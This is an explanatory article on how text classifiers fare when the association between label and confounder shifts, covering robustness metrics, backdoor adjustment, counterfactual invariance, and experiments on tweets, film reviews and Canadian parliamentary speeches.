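| Score | Uses g and w, b = 0.9 | Uses g and w, b = 0.1 | Uses g only, either b |
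|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Worst accuracy at one value of Z | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Worst accuracy in one cell | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

**Accuracy curves.** A plot of accuracy against test bias for a single classifier loses the least information. Landeiro and Culotta's version averages over all training biases at each test bias, so it combines results from classifiers that the shift helps and classifiers that it harms. They present this plot as the average case and their plot of accuracy against delta as the worst case.

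Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, fit a straight line to AUPRC against log alpha in the test set. The closer the slope is to zero, the more robust they consider the classifier. But a classifier that ranks documents at random also has a slope of zero, because its AUPRC equals the positive rate whatever the association between Y and Z. The slope therefore has to be read alongside the AUPRC values.

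AUPRC also depends on how common positive documents are, because precision is the share of flagged documents that are positive. Ding and colleagues therefore report results separately for three overall positive rates. For one classifier of clinical notes, the slope was −0.035 when 20% of notes were positive, −0.044 at 48% and −0.028 at 72%. Slopes are comparable only at the same positive rate and with the same logarithm base. In base 10, a slope of −0.035 means that AUPRC falls by 0.04 as alpha rises from 1/4 to 4, whereas in natural logarithms it would mean a fall of 0.10.

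The spacing of the test sets also affects the fitted line. In the earlier study of clinical notes, Ding and colleagues took steps of 0.05 in alpha from 0 to 10, which puts 20 values below 1 and 180 above. They noted the uneven density on the log scale as a limitation. The later study used reciprocal values such as 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, which are evenly spaced on the log scale.

**Mean and spread.** Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, measure robustness by the standard deviation of F1 across shifts. In 2018 they combined it with the mean into a score for choosing the adjustment strength v, a setting of their remedy:

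score = mean F1 − (1/λ) · standard deviation of F1.

The default λ is 1, and a larger value gives less weight to robustness. The same calculation works for accuracy. Over nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9, the rule that uses g and w has a mean accuracy of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so it scores 0.61. The rule that uses only g scores 0.70.

This score depends heavily on which shifts the experimenter includes. An even grid from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a complete reversal the same weight as no change. When Landeiro and Culotta measured shifts that arose over time in politicians' tweets, delta ranged only from −0.1 to 0.4. A practitioner who expects shifts of that size would do better to average over a narrower range.

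The meaning of **worst-group accuracy** depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If each cell is a group, the score should not change with the test mix, as the last row of the table shows. If each value of Z is a group, the score changes with b because the mix of positive and negative documents within each group changes.

Tan and colleagues appear to use the second definition, since they calculate their metrics for each source. They found that worst-group accuracy was close to linear in log alpha, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. The four-cell formula makes this much less surprising, because accuracy at each source is linear in b, and b rises along a gentle S-curve as log alpha goes from −1 to 1. A straight line will therefore fit well as long as the same source remains the worst. The slope is still informative because it differs between classifiers.

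### Shifts that resampling cannot produce

Every test set in these experiments comes from the same collection as the training set, so the experiments don't test what happens when the wording changes along with the positive rates. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation leaves out the distribution of X. In practice, the wording and the positive rates may often change together. For example, when a hospital stops selecting notes that probably mention drug abuse, its positive rate falls, and its positive notes may also mention drug abuse less explicitly than before. The classifier would then be less accurate on those notes, and the four numbers from the original test would overestimate its performance.

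A researcher with labelled documents from the new setting can check for this by measuring accuracy in each cell again. If the four accuracies are unchanged within sampling error, the new mix accounts for any change in overall accuracy. If they have changed, something within the cells is different, such as the wording or the way people assign labels.

The same caution applies to a use that Tan and colleagues suggest for their fitted lines. Practitioners would test a classifier at many values of alpha before deployment, then monitor alpha in the incoming data to estimate live performance. This could help when there are too few new labelled documents for resampling. But alpha is uncertain in a small sample, and the estimate depends on the wording within each cell staying the same.

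Resampling also becomes difficult when the confounder has more than two values. Two binary confounders create eight cells, and Landeiro and Culotta's plots for two confounders have blank areas where they could not build the required datasets. Tan and colleagues point out that with hundreds of rare diagnoses as the confounder, the rarest would limit the size of the entire sample. A researcher has to divide a continuous confounder, such as exposure to pollution, into ranges before there are cells to sample from.

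## What a robust classifier must do

A robust classifier keeps its accuracy when the mix of the four cells changes. In the two-word example, it has to rely on g and ignore w. The training data make this possible because they include Z, and among texts with the same Z only g predicts the label. Landeiro and Culotta use Z to correct the word weights. Veitch and colleagues instead define how predictions should behave when the confounder changes, and derive testable conditions.

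### Backdoor adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta's algorithm, backdoor adjustment, has four steps:

1. Add Z to the inputs as two extra features, one for each value.
2. Fit a classifier that estimates P(y|x,z), the probability of the label given both the words and the confounder. They use logistic regression.
3. Estimate P(z) as the share of training documents with each value of Z.
4. For a new document, whose Z is unknown, calculate P(y|x,z) once for each value of z and average the results with the weights P(z).

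In symbols, the adjusted prediction is

Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z).

This resembles the law of total probability, but that law uses different weights:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x).

If the weights were P(z|x), the classifier would infer Z from words like w and then apply the training positive rate for that value of Z. Adding Z to the inputs would then achieve nothing, because the result would be the same confounded prediction that ordinary training approximates. Using P(z) instead corrects for the confounding because these weights don't depend on the document's words.

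The next table applies both averages to the two-word example, where P(z) is 0.5 for each value and the training bias is 0.9.

| Words in the text | P(y=1) if Z=1 | P(y=1) if Z=0 | Average with P(z given x) | Average with P(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and w | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| g only | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| w only | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

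Once Z is known, w makes no difference, so the first two columns depend only on g. The weights P(z|x) make the prediction depend on w again, and a text with w alone is classified as positive. With fixed weights, the classifier again relies only on g and classifies the same text as negative. It is right for 70% of texts both in training and in use.

The adjusted values are poor estimates of how often texts are positive. In training and in use, 70% of the texts that contain g are positive, but their adjusted value is 0.58. Anyone who needs accurate probabilities, for instance to estimate how common the label is, would have to recalibrate the values.

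Averaging helps even when the source of a new document is known. A classifier given the true Z would label every text with Z=1 positive and every text with Z=0 negative, because the first column is always above 0.5 and the second always below. It would then mislabel most texts once the positive rates reverse.

Landeiro and Culotta took the backdoor adjustment formula from causal inference, where Judea Pearl uses it to calculate P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x instead of observing it. The formula is valid if Z meets the backdoor criterion, which requires that X not influence Z and that Z block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Landeiro and Culotta's graph meets the criterion because its arrow runs from the text to the label. In many tasks, such as classifying reviews by sentiment, the arrow should run the other way because the reviewer's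 opinion produces the review. The adjusted value then has no causal meaning, though the method can still improve prediction.

In logistic regression, the adjusted prediction rises with the total weight of the words in a document. The method therefore ranks documents by that total alone, so it works only as well as step 2 separates the effect of the words from the effect of Z.

### Adjustment strength

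That separation is harder than in the two-word example. A text classifier has thousands of word features and only two features for the confounder. It also usually has L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that discourages overfitting. The penalty is smaller for many small weights than for one large weight, so the classifier can encode the confounder across many words with little penalty, even when Z is among its inputs.

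Landeiro and Culotta counter this with the adjustment strength v. They set the feature for the document's own value of Z to v and the other to 0. With a larger v, a smaller weight has the same effect on the prediction, and the penalty falls with the square of the weight. At v = 10, the confounder features can make the same contribution as at v = 1 with a hundredth of the penalty.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 words each mark the confounder perfectly, and the classifier needs a fixed difference in log-odds between the two groups. The weights with the smallest regularization penalty put a share of v²/(v² + 50) of that difference on the confounder features and the rest on the words. The confounder features' share is 2% at v = 1, 67% at v = 10 and 99.5% at v = 100. Real words mark the confounder less clearly, so the confounder features carry a larger share even at a low v.

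Landeiro and Culotta describe the mechanism as deliberate undertraining. When a few inputs predict the label very well, the weights of weaker inputs that carry the same information stay too small. Undertraining is usually a fault. They cite a self-driving system that learned to follow a prominent ditch beside the road and did badly on roads without one. Here the researcher wants undertraining, because the inputs it affects are the words that indicate Z.

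Their word weights for predicting Twitter users' city, with gender as the confounder and a training bias of 0.9, fit this explanation. At v = 10, the weights of the ten words most closely associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", moved close to zero. The weights of the ten words most closely associated with the city, such as "freeway" and "brooklyn", shrank only a little. Under a large shift, accuracy was low and flat for v below 0.1, then rose and levelled off about 15 percentage points higher from about v = 10.

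A researcher can choose v without any data from the later setting. Landeiro and Culotta repeatedly resample the training data into pairs of tuning and validation sets, with biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in each. They fit a model for every candidate v, by default 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and keep the value with the highest mean F1 minus spread. A finer search on the Twitter data gave v = 10 when the two terms had equal weight, 5 when F1 had more weight, and eventually 50 as the weight on robustness increased.

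Landeiro and Culotta offer undertraining as an informal intuition, without proof. The intuition is also specific to linear models with fixed features and an L2 penalty. A neural network that computes its own features can rescale them during training, so a larger v may not have the same effect.

### Counterfactual invariance

Backdoor adjustment is a procedure, and it leaves open what property a robust classifier should have. Veitch and colleagues take theirs from a common kind of test, in which someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the confounder had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

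f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except possibly in cases with probability zero. In the smoking example, the classifier would have to make the same prediction about a woman's tweets as about the tweets she would have written as a man.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, for a confounder Z with discrete values such as gender or hospital, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the text that Z does not influence. If g is such a part, a rule based on g alone is invariant, but a rule that uses w is not, because changing Z adds or removes w in some texts.

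We cannot observe the tweets that the same person would have written as a man, so we cannot check the definition directly. But it implies that predictions are statistically independent of the confounder, which we can test with ordinary data. The form of independence depends on whether the label produces the text or the text determines the label.

### When the label produces the text

A reviewer's opinion exists before the review, and a patient's drug use exists before the note that mentions it. In such cases an invariant predictor must satisfy

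f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that among documents with the same label, predictions are independent of the confounder. This is the equalized odds criterion from fairness research.

Predictions may still differ between values of Z overall. In the training data of the two-word example, g occurs in 66% of the texts with Z=1 and 34% of those with Z=0, because most positive texts have Z=1. Requiring equal predictions at both values of Z without conditioning on the label would force the classifier to stop using g, its only genuine cue.

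For yes-or-no predictions, the condition means that A(1,1) = A(1,0) for positive documents and A(0,1) = A(0,0) for negative ones, though accuracy may differ between positives and negatives. The rule that uses only g meets the condition, but the rule that uses g or w does not. By the four-cell formula, a classifier that meets the condition has the same accuracy at every test bias, as long as P(Y) and the wording within cells don't change.

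Tan and colleagues state this as a proposition about provenance shift. If a predictor is counterfactually invariant, its risk, meaning its expected loss, does not change when P(Y|Z) changes, as long as P(Y) stays the same. They claim this where the label produces the text and, with further assumptions, where the text determines the label. The proof substitutes the independence condition into the distribution of predictions:

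P(f(X)=ŷ) = Σ_y Σ_z P(ŷ | y, z) · P(y | z) · P(z)

= Σ_y P(ŷ | y) · Σ_z P(y | z) · P(z)

= Σ_y P(ŷ | y) · P(y).

The positive rates P(y|z) have dropped out. Strictly, this shows only that the mix of predictions stays the same, which is not enough for constant risk. A rule that flags every text with w flags 25% of texts both in training and in use, but its accuracy falls from 62% to 38%. The proof needs one more step. Expected loss is

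Σ_y P(y) · Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | y) · L(ŷ, y),

where L is the loss from predicting ŷ when the label is y. If P(ŷ|y) and P(y) stay the same, so does the expected loss.

### When the text determines the label

Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text precedes the label. Veitch and colleagues show that in this case, if an unrecorded common cause links the label to the confounder Z, an invariant predictor f satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, without conditioning on the label.

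Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and half are favourable, independently of each other. Favourable reviews get more helpful votes, but only because books attract both cheerful reviewers and generous readers. The chance that readers find a review helpful is:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 50% |
| Not detailed | 50% | 10% |

A predictor that uses only detail treats favourable and unfavourable reviews alike, so it satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z. But among helpful reviews, 64% of favourable and 83% of unfavourable reviews are detailed, because readers are less generous to unfavourable reviews, which usually need detail to count as helpful. The predictor therefore violates f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and a researcher who enforced that condition would penalise it for using the right information.

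The condition changes again if the association comes from selection, as when someone chooses reviews for the dataset by their label and tone. The correct condition is then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious. An association is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the label depends only on the part of the text that Z does not influence.

This distinction affects the resampling experiments, because resampling by label and confounder is itself a form of selection. In the review example, suppose the generous readers move to products with unfavourable reviews, which reverses the association. The rule based on detail is right for 70% of reviews both before and after the reversal, but the four-cell formula predicts 78% afterwards because it wrongly assumes that the wording within each cell stays the same. Veitch and colleagues avoided this problem in their helpfulness experiment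 by changing how many votes counted as "helpful", using different thresholds for favourable and unfavourable reviews. This created the association without selecting reviews by their label.

Balancing the training data can interfere with the condition too. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) proves that making Y and Z independent by resampling or reweighting can create new dependencies elsewhere. In the review example, half of both the favourable and the unfavourable reviews are detailed before balancing, but afterwards 40% of favourable and 60% of unfavourable reviews are. Enforcing f(X) ⊥ Z on the balanced data would discard part of the genuine cue. In the paper's experiment on Amazon reviews, penalising dependence between f(X) and Z stabilised accuracy across shifts when the model was trained on the original data, but medium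 penalties on balanced data made accuracy less stable.

Tan and colleagues' proposition is weakest in this setting. They restate Veitch and colleagues' result for selected data, but instead of requiring that Y and Z have no common cause, they require that changing Z would not change the label. The review example meets this requirement because tone itself has no effect on votes, but f(X) ⊥ Z | Y fails. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that f(X) ⊥ Z is the right target when there is an unobserved common cause and the text determines the label.

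### What the graph has to contain

If X ← Z → Y is the whole graph, the independence condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is useless. The text X then depends only on Z, so P(f(X)|y,z) = P(f(X)|z), while the condition requires P(f(X)|y,z) = P(f(X)|y). When every combination of Y and Z occurs, both equations can hold only if predictions are independent of the label as well as the confounder, so a robust classifier could only guess. Tan and colleagues' proposition avoids this problem because its two cases add a link between X and Y.

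If the graph also has an arrow from Y to X, so that the confounder Z causes the label and the label causes the words, changing Z changes even the genuine cues. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not influence, directly or indirectly. If Z influences all of them, the only invariant functions are constants. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone picked a model's probabilities at random.

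Veitch and colleagues' graphs avoid this by treating the association between Y and Z as non-causal, the result of a common cause or selection. This assumption fits hospitals whose staff sampled notes differently, since the hospital didn't make its patients use drugs. It fits less well when the confounder affects the label, as age may affect health. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is still useful there, because a word that depends only on the label satisfies it even if Z influences the label.

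### Independence is weaker than invariance

A predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose a classifier flags half of women's texts and half of men's. The recorded data would look the same whether changing the writer's gender would flip every prediction or none. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions gives a lower limit on the probability that a prediction would stay the same under such a change.

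If a classifier is equally accurate in every cell and the wording within cells does not change, its accuracy stays the same under confounding shift, even if changing a person's gender would change some individual predictions. Such changes matter more to someone who wants each person to receive the same prediction regardless of gender.

Enforcing independence can also bring a classifier closer to invariance in practice. Veitch and colleagues added one of two endings to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, with the ending indicating the value of an artificial confounder, Z. They fine-tuned a neural language model, BERT, to predict the rating, with a penalty for differences between the predictions at the two values of Z, calculated separately for each label. They then swapped the endings in test reviews and found that the penalty lowered the share of predictions that changed, to 1.4%.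 A penalty for violating f(X) ⊥ Z, the wrong condition here, lowered it to 2.8% at best and reduced accuracy. This test covers only a known, artificial change of wording, and nobody can generate the exact counterfactual text for a different gender or hospital.

Making a classifier independent of one confounder also doesn't protect it against another. Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, with coloured noise as the confounder and the position of a green cross as a second misleading cue. They balanced the data so that colour was not associated with the label, but the position of the cross still was. When they also penalised violations of f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, with colour as Z, accuracy held up on the training distribution but was low on images where neither cue was associated with the label. Accuracy in the worst group was at chance. They suspect that the network relied on the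 cross alone.

### The cost when nothing shifts

A classifier that ignores the confounder loses accuracy wherever the training association still holds. The table below compares the rule that uses only g, which is right for 70% of texts whatever the test bias, with the best rule for a training bias of 0.9. The last column gives the test bias at which the two rules are equally accurate.

| How clearly the text indicates Z | Loss without a shift (b = 0.9) | Gain after a full reversal (b = 0.1) | Equal accuracy at |
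|---|---|---|---|
| w in 40% of Z=1 texts, 10% of Z=0 texts | 1 point | 11 points | b = 0.83 |
| w in 80% of Z=1 texts, 10% of Z=0 texts | 8 points | 48 points | b = 0.79 |
| Z is certain from the text | 20 points | 60 points | b = 0.70 |

Ignoring the confounder reduces performance most when the text reveals it clearly, which is also when a reversal of its relationship with the label is most harmful to an ordinarily trained classifier. Someone who expects the positive rate at Z=1 to stay between 0.85 and 0.95 would do better with ordinary training in all three cases.

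The accuracy that robust methods lose when the correlation has not changed varies between experiments. On the Twitter data, backdoor adjustment with v = 10 was at most about 2 points less accurate than the other methods. Veitch and colleagues report somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set, without giving a single figure. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with colour alone, a network with ordinary training scored 94% where the colour went with the label and 72% where it did not. A network trained on balanced data scored 88% in the second case. Its accuracy hardly depended on colour, so it would presumably have scored about the same in the first case, roughly 6 points below the network with ordinary training.

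Veitch and colleagues also prove that invariance is the best protection against the worst possible shift if the association is purely spurious, every value of Z occurs with more than one label, and the conditions on the causal structure hold. Under these conditions, any predictor that does better in one population by using the association does worse in another where the association is reversed.

The guarantee fails for words that depend on both the label and the confounder. For example, a word might appear exactly when a text is positive and Z=1. An invariant predictor can't use this word, because changing Z from 1 to 0 would remove it. If the texts contain no other evidence and half are positive, the invariant predictor is right half the time. A classifier that labels texts positive only when they contain the word is right for 95% of texts at a bias of 0.9 and 55% at 0.1. Its accuracy is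 unstable but higher than the invariant predictor's in both populations.

Backdoor adjustment can keep such words, which is sometimes a disadvantage. Once Z is known, the mixed word v from the earlier example (not the adjustment strength) is evidence against the positive label. Adjustment gives it the correct sign, with an adjusted value of 0.47 for texts with the word and 0.51 for texts without it. But a classifier based on this word alone would be right for only 43% of texts at the training bias of 0.9, compared with 67% at 0.1. The word is more common at Z=1, so at the training bias the classifier labels many positive texts negative.

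## Controlled experiments on tweets and film reviews

Landeiro and Culotta made the first direct measurements of the harm from confounding shift in two experiments, which they published in 2016 and analysed further in 2018. To their knowledge, theirs was the first large-scale study of ways to reduce the effect of confounders in text classifiers. They used only forms of logistic regression on word indicators, so their results are for simple linear models.

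### The two datasets

In the first experiment, a classifier predicts from people's tweets whether they live in New York or Los Angeles, and gender is the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta collected tweets with geographic coordinates over four days in June 2015, about 247,000 from New York and 219,000 from Los Angeles. To filter out bots, celebrities and marketing accounts, they removed users with fewer than 10 or more than 1,000 followers or friends, and users with more than 5,000 posts. They used US census data to infer gender from first names and dropped users whose names were ambiguous. They gathered up to 3,200 tweets from each remaining user and recorded which of about 22,000 words the user had written at least once.

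The final dataset has 6,000 users, 1,500 for each combination of city and gender. Gender is fairly easy to infer from their tweets. When Landeiro and Culotta reused the data in 2017, a separate classifier inferred gender with an F1 score of 0.784, compared with 0.64 for the Yelp reviews.

The second experiment uses 50,000 reviews from IMDb, an online film database. The label is whether the review is favourable, and the confounder is whether the film is a horror film. Landeiro and Culotta removed very common English words and words that appeared fewer than 10 times. The four combinations of label and confounder are very uneven in size. About 18% of the films are horror films, and only 5% of favourable reviews are of horror films.

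In both experiments, the training bias and the test bias each ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, with five random splits for each of the 81 pairs.

### The competing methods

They compared six classifiers:

- Plain logistic regression, which ignores the confounder.
- Backdoor adjustment with v = 1.
- Backdoor adjustment with v = 10, called strong adjustment below.
- Subsampling, which discards training documents until all four cells are the same size and then fits a plain logistic regression.
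- Matching, which pairs each training document with another that has the same value of Z and the opposite label. The classifier learns to tell the two documents in each pair apart.
- Joint prediction, which estimates the probability of each combination of Y and Z, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that share a label.

All the methods except plain regression use the recorded confounder Z in training, but joint prediction cannot correct for it even in principle. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations of label and Z weights each value of Z by P(z|x), which gives the same confounded prediction as plain regression. Joint prediction is a useful comparison because it shows whether access to Z in training is enough by itself to correct for confounding.

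### Results on Twitter

Plain logistic regression classified about 85% of users correctly when the association between city and gender stayed the same, but only about 60% under the largest shifts. Strong adjustment classified about 81% correctly under those shifts. Random guessing would have been correct for 50%.

Strong adjustment and subsampling outperformed all other methods when delta was at least 0.6 in either direction. The table gives the approximate gaps Landeiro and Culotta report for these large shifts.

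| Method | Accuracy relative to strong adjustment |
|---|---|
| Subsampling | About the same |
| Backdoor adjustment, v = 1 | 15 points lower |
| Plain logistic regression | 20 points lower |
| Matching | 20 points lower |
| Joint prediction | Up to 30 points lower |

They also swapped the two variables, predicting gender with city as the confounder, and got similar results.

The experiment shows that the change in the mix of users caused the loss, because the experimenters changed only that mix. A shortage of data can explain little of the 25-point drop. The training sets tend to shrink as the bias grows, but the classifier with strong adjustment learned from the same small sets and lost only a few points.

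The four-cell formula can be used to estimate how errors are split between groups of users. Suppose a plain classifier trained at a bias of 0.9 is right for 85% of users at the same test bias and 60% at a test bias of 0.1. It must then be right for about 88% of users who fit the training association (men in New York and women in Los Angeles), but only about 57% of men in Los Angeles and women in New York, which is not much better than chance. With strong adjustment, these figures would be about 83% and 81%. The estimates are rough because the 85% is an average over nine training biases.

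Strong adjustment lowered performance by at most about 2 points when nothing shifted, but this figure is also an average over the nine biases. One of them is 0.5, where gender does not help predict the city, so ignoring it does not lower performance. The loss is therefore probably above 2 points for a classifier trained at 0.1 or 0.9.

When delta was between −0.4 and 0.4, only plain regression and backdoor adjustment with v = 1 did better than strong adjustment. Subsampling did worse than strong adjustment in this range, although it did about as well under large shifts. It discards 80% of the training users at a bias of 0.9, which reduces accuracy whether or not the association later changes.

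Landeiro and Culotta suspect that joint prediction did badly because it has to learn more from the same limited data. This may explain why it did worse than plain regression, but more data would only have made it perform as well as plain regression, which also fails under a large shift.

The poor result for matching is harder to explain. Both users in a pair have the same gender, so gendered words shouldn't help tell them apart. Matching may do poorly because it reuses a few users many times. At a bias of 0.9, only one in ten men in the training set lives in Los Angeles, and each of them appears in about ten pairs. The classifier could learn words that are typical of those few men but not of others. Landeiro and Culotta did not test this.

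### Results on film reviews

On IMDb, backdoor adjustment was again the most robust method at both strengths, but there was much less room for improvement. All methods except subsampling stayed between roughly 75% and 81% accuracy across the range of shifts. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films.

The sampling formulas support their explanation. Suppose that 18% of reviews concern horror films and half of all reviews are favourable. Moving b from 0.9 to 0.1 reverses the positive rate for horror films, but the overall rate must stay at 50%, so the rate for all other films rises only from 41% to 59%. If the accuracies in the four cells differed as much as they seem to on Twitter, the reversal would lower accuracy by 9 points instead of 25. The actual loss should be smaller still, because the association in the training data is also weaker and the classifier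 should therefore rely less on words about horror.

Subsampling was about 10 points less accurate than the other methods on IMDb. It cuts every cell to the size of the smallest one, and the horror cells are small even when there is no association to remove. The next table shows how much of the training data subsampling keeps under the same assumptions.

| Training bias | Twitter | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
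| 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 20% | 7% |

Most of this waste is avoidable. Removing the association requires horror films and other films to have the same positive rate, but the two groups can differ in size. Balancing favourable and unfavourable reviews within each group would keep 71% of the IMDb training data at a bias of 0.9. On Twitter it would keep 20%, the same as before, because there are equal numbers of men and women. The 10-point loss is therefore evidence against equalising all four cells when the confounder is rare, but it provides little evidence about milder forms of balancing.

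### The significance tests

Landeiro and Culotta used a paired t-test to compare strong adjustment with plain regression at each value of delta, making 32 comparisons across the two datasets. Strong adjustment was significantly better in 19 (p < 0.01) and plain regression in 8. The other 5 showed no significant difference. Plain regression did as well or slightly better when the training and test associations were similar, and strong adjustment did better when they were very different.

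The tally combines two datasets whose results differ. The Twitter plot has 17 values of delta, and strong adjustment beat plain regression at the 12 with an absolute value of at least 0.6. If all 12 differences were significant, strong adjustment won at most 7 of the 15 comparisons on film reviews.

A grid with more small shifts would have favoured plain regression. The experiments measure how much accuracy falls under a given shift, but not how often shifts of that size occur. Delta never exceeded 0.4 in the politicians' tweets, and at shifts of that size plain regression did slightly better than strong adjustment on the Twitter users in these experiments.

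### What happens to the word weights

The word weights help explain why strong adjustment did better on Twitter. At a training bias of 0.9, strong adjustment brought the weights of the ten words most associated with gender close to zero, but only slightly reduced the weights of the ten most associated with city. Landeiro and Culotta measured association with the χ² statistic.

All ten gender words, such as "makeup" and "leggings", suggest that the writer is a woman. In this training set, 90% of the New Yorkers are men and 90% of the people in Los Angeles are women, so these words also suggest Los Angeles. Their weights were already small in the plain classifier. The weights changed less with v = 1 than with strong adjustment, which is consistent with the lower accuracy of the v = 1 version under large shifts.

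These small weights can lower a classifier's accuracy by 25 points because the classifier adds up the weights of all the words a person has used, and someone with 3,200 tweets has used many. If each gendered word has a weight of −0.05 for New York, and the average woman has used 30 more of these words than the average man, her predicted log-odds of living in New York are 1.5 lower than his, which divides the odds by about 4.5. She would have to use five place words with a weight of 0.3 each to cancel this out. Deleting "makeup", "bestie" and a few other conspicuous words would barely change the total.

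### Simpson's paradox in the weights

Simpson's paradox, the reversal seen earlier with the word v, can also give useful words in the Twitter data the wrong sign. For example, people in Los Angeles might use a word more than New Yorkers do, and men might use it more than women do. The percentages below are invented.

| Share who use the word | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 40% |
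| Women | 20% | 10% |
| All users, training bias 0.5 | 35% | 25% |
| All users, training bias 0.9 | 23% | 37% |

Among men and women taken separately, the word is evidence for Los Angeles. But at a bias of 0.9, it is evidence for New York in the pooled data, because most of the New Yorkers are men, and men use the word more than women do.

The size of the bias determines which words reverse. Let c be the difference between the cities within each gender (10 points here) and g the difference between men and women within each city (30 points). With half of the users in each city and half of each gender, the difference between the cities in the pooled data is

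c − (2b − 1) · g.

The sign flips when (2b − 1) · g is larger than c, which happens here once b exceeds two thirds. At a bias of 0.6, a word's sign flips only if its gender difference is more than five times its city difference. At 0.9, the gender difference only has to be more than 1.25 times the city difference, so many more words flip. When b is below 0.5, the sign also flips for Los Angeles words that women use more than men. This calculation treats each word separately, but the weights in a logistic regression also depend on the other words, so it explains the trend without predicting exact numbers.

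To count the reversals, Landeiro and Culotta fitted each type of classifier to all the users, then to the men and the women separately. They counted a word as showing the paradox if its weight had one sign in the pooled fit and the opposite sign in both separate fits. With strong adjustment, the share of such words stayed fairly constant at every bias. For the other classifiers they plotted, it rose quickly as the bias approached 0.1 or 0.9. Their plot covers a range from about 2% to 10%, and 10% of the vocabulary would be about 2,200 words. They saw a similar pattern on IMDb.

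Some of these reversals must be noise, because they also became more common with subsampling, whose balanced training data contain no association between city and gender that could reverse a sign. At an extreme bias, subsampling leaves few users to train on, so weights close to zero can change sign by chance. Chance probably contributes to the rise for plain regression too, because the separate fits for men and women include few users from the rarer city. But the same shortage affected strong adjustment, which showed no comparable rise, so confounding probably accounts for much of the increase in plain regression.

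Landeiro and Culotta conclude that backdoor adjustment makes a classifier more robust by shrinking the weights of words that indicate the confounder and correcting weights whose signs the confounder had reversed.

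## Shifts that arose without an experimenter

Natural shifts, unlike imposed ones, usually come with other changes, such as new vocabulary. Landeiro and Culotta studied two natural shifts in politics. In Canada, a change of government completely reversed one association, while in the United States, the association between party and tweeting about healthcare changed gradually.

### A change of government in Canada

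Political scientists measure how partisan debates are by training classifiers to predict politicians' parties from their speeches. In *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech by ideology*, Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) suspected that such classifiers respond more to whether a party is in government than to what it believes. They compared the 36th Canadian Parliament, in which the Liberals governed and the conservative parties were in opposition, with the 39th, in which the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition.

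Here the label is the party and the confounder is whether that party is in government. If we leave out the smaller left-wing parties, the share of Liberals among government members fell from 100% to 0%. The correlation between being Liberal and being in government went from 1 to −1, so delta is 2, the largest possible value.

Hirst and colleagues merged each member's speeches into one document and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the words. The table gives its accuracy on the English text. The last column is the score from assigning every member to the larger party in the training data.

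| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always the larger party in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 36th | 39th | 43.3% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5% | 36.2% | 34.5% |

Some drop in performance was likely anyway, because the two Parliaments debated different issues. But Hirst and colleagues argue that a classifier facing only new issues would still score well above the baseline of always choosing the larger party in the test data. Theirs scored below that baseline, which they take as a sign that it was confusing the two parties with each other.

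The classifier may instead have defaulted to the larger party in its training data. Across both languages and all their settings, 19 of the 24 accuracies are within 3 points of what it would score by putting everyone in that party (last column). A classifier might do this if it found few familiar cues. If it had still recognised government members as reliably as before, and called them all Liberals, it would have scored close to zero in the 39th Parliament. Overall accuracy can't show whether the classifier swapped the parties or defaulted to one of them.

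The words themselves are better evidence. In question period, "we", "member", "bloc" and "québécois" were among the ten most typical Liberal words in the 36th Parliament and among the ten most typical Conservative words in the 39th. "Prime", as in "Prime Minister", changed from a conservative word to a Liberal one. Positive emotion words were also associated with whichever party governed. When Hirst and colleagues grouped the left-wing opposition parties with the conservatives in the 36th Parliament, accuracy hardly changed, although the left-wing parties and the conservatives have little ideology in common. In the 39th, grouping the left-wing parties with the Liberals lowered accuracy by 10 points in question period and by about 1 point in debates.

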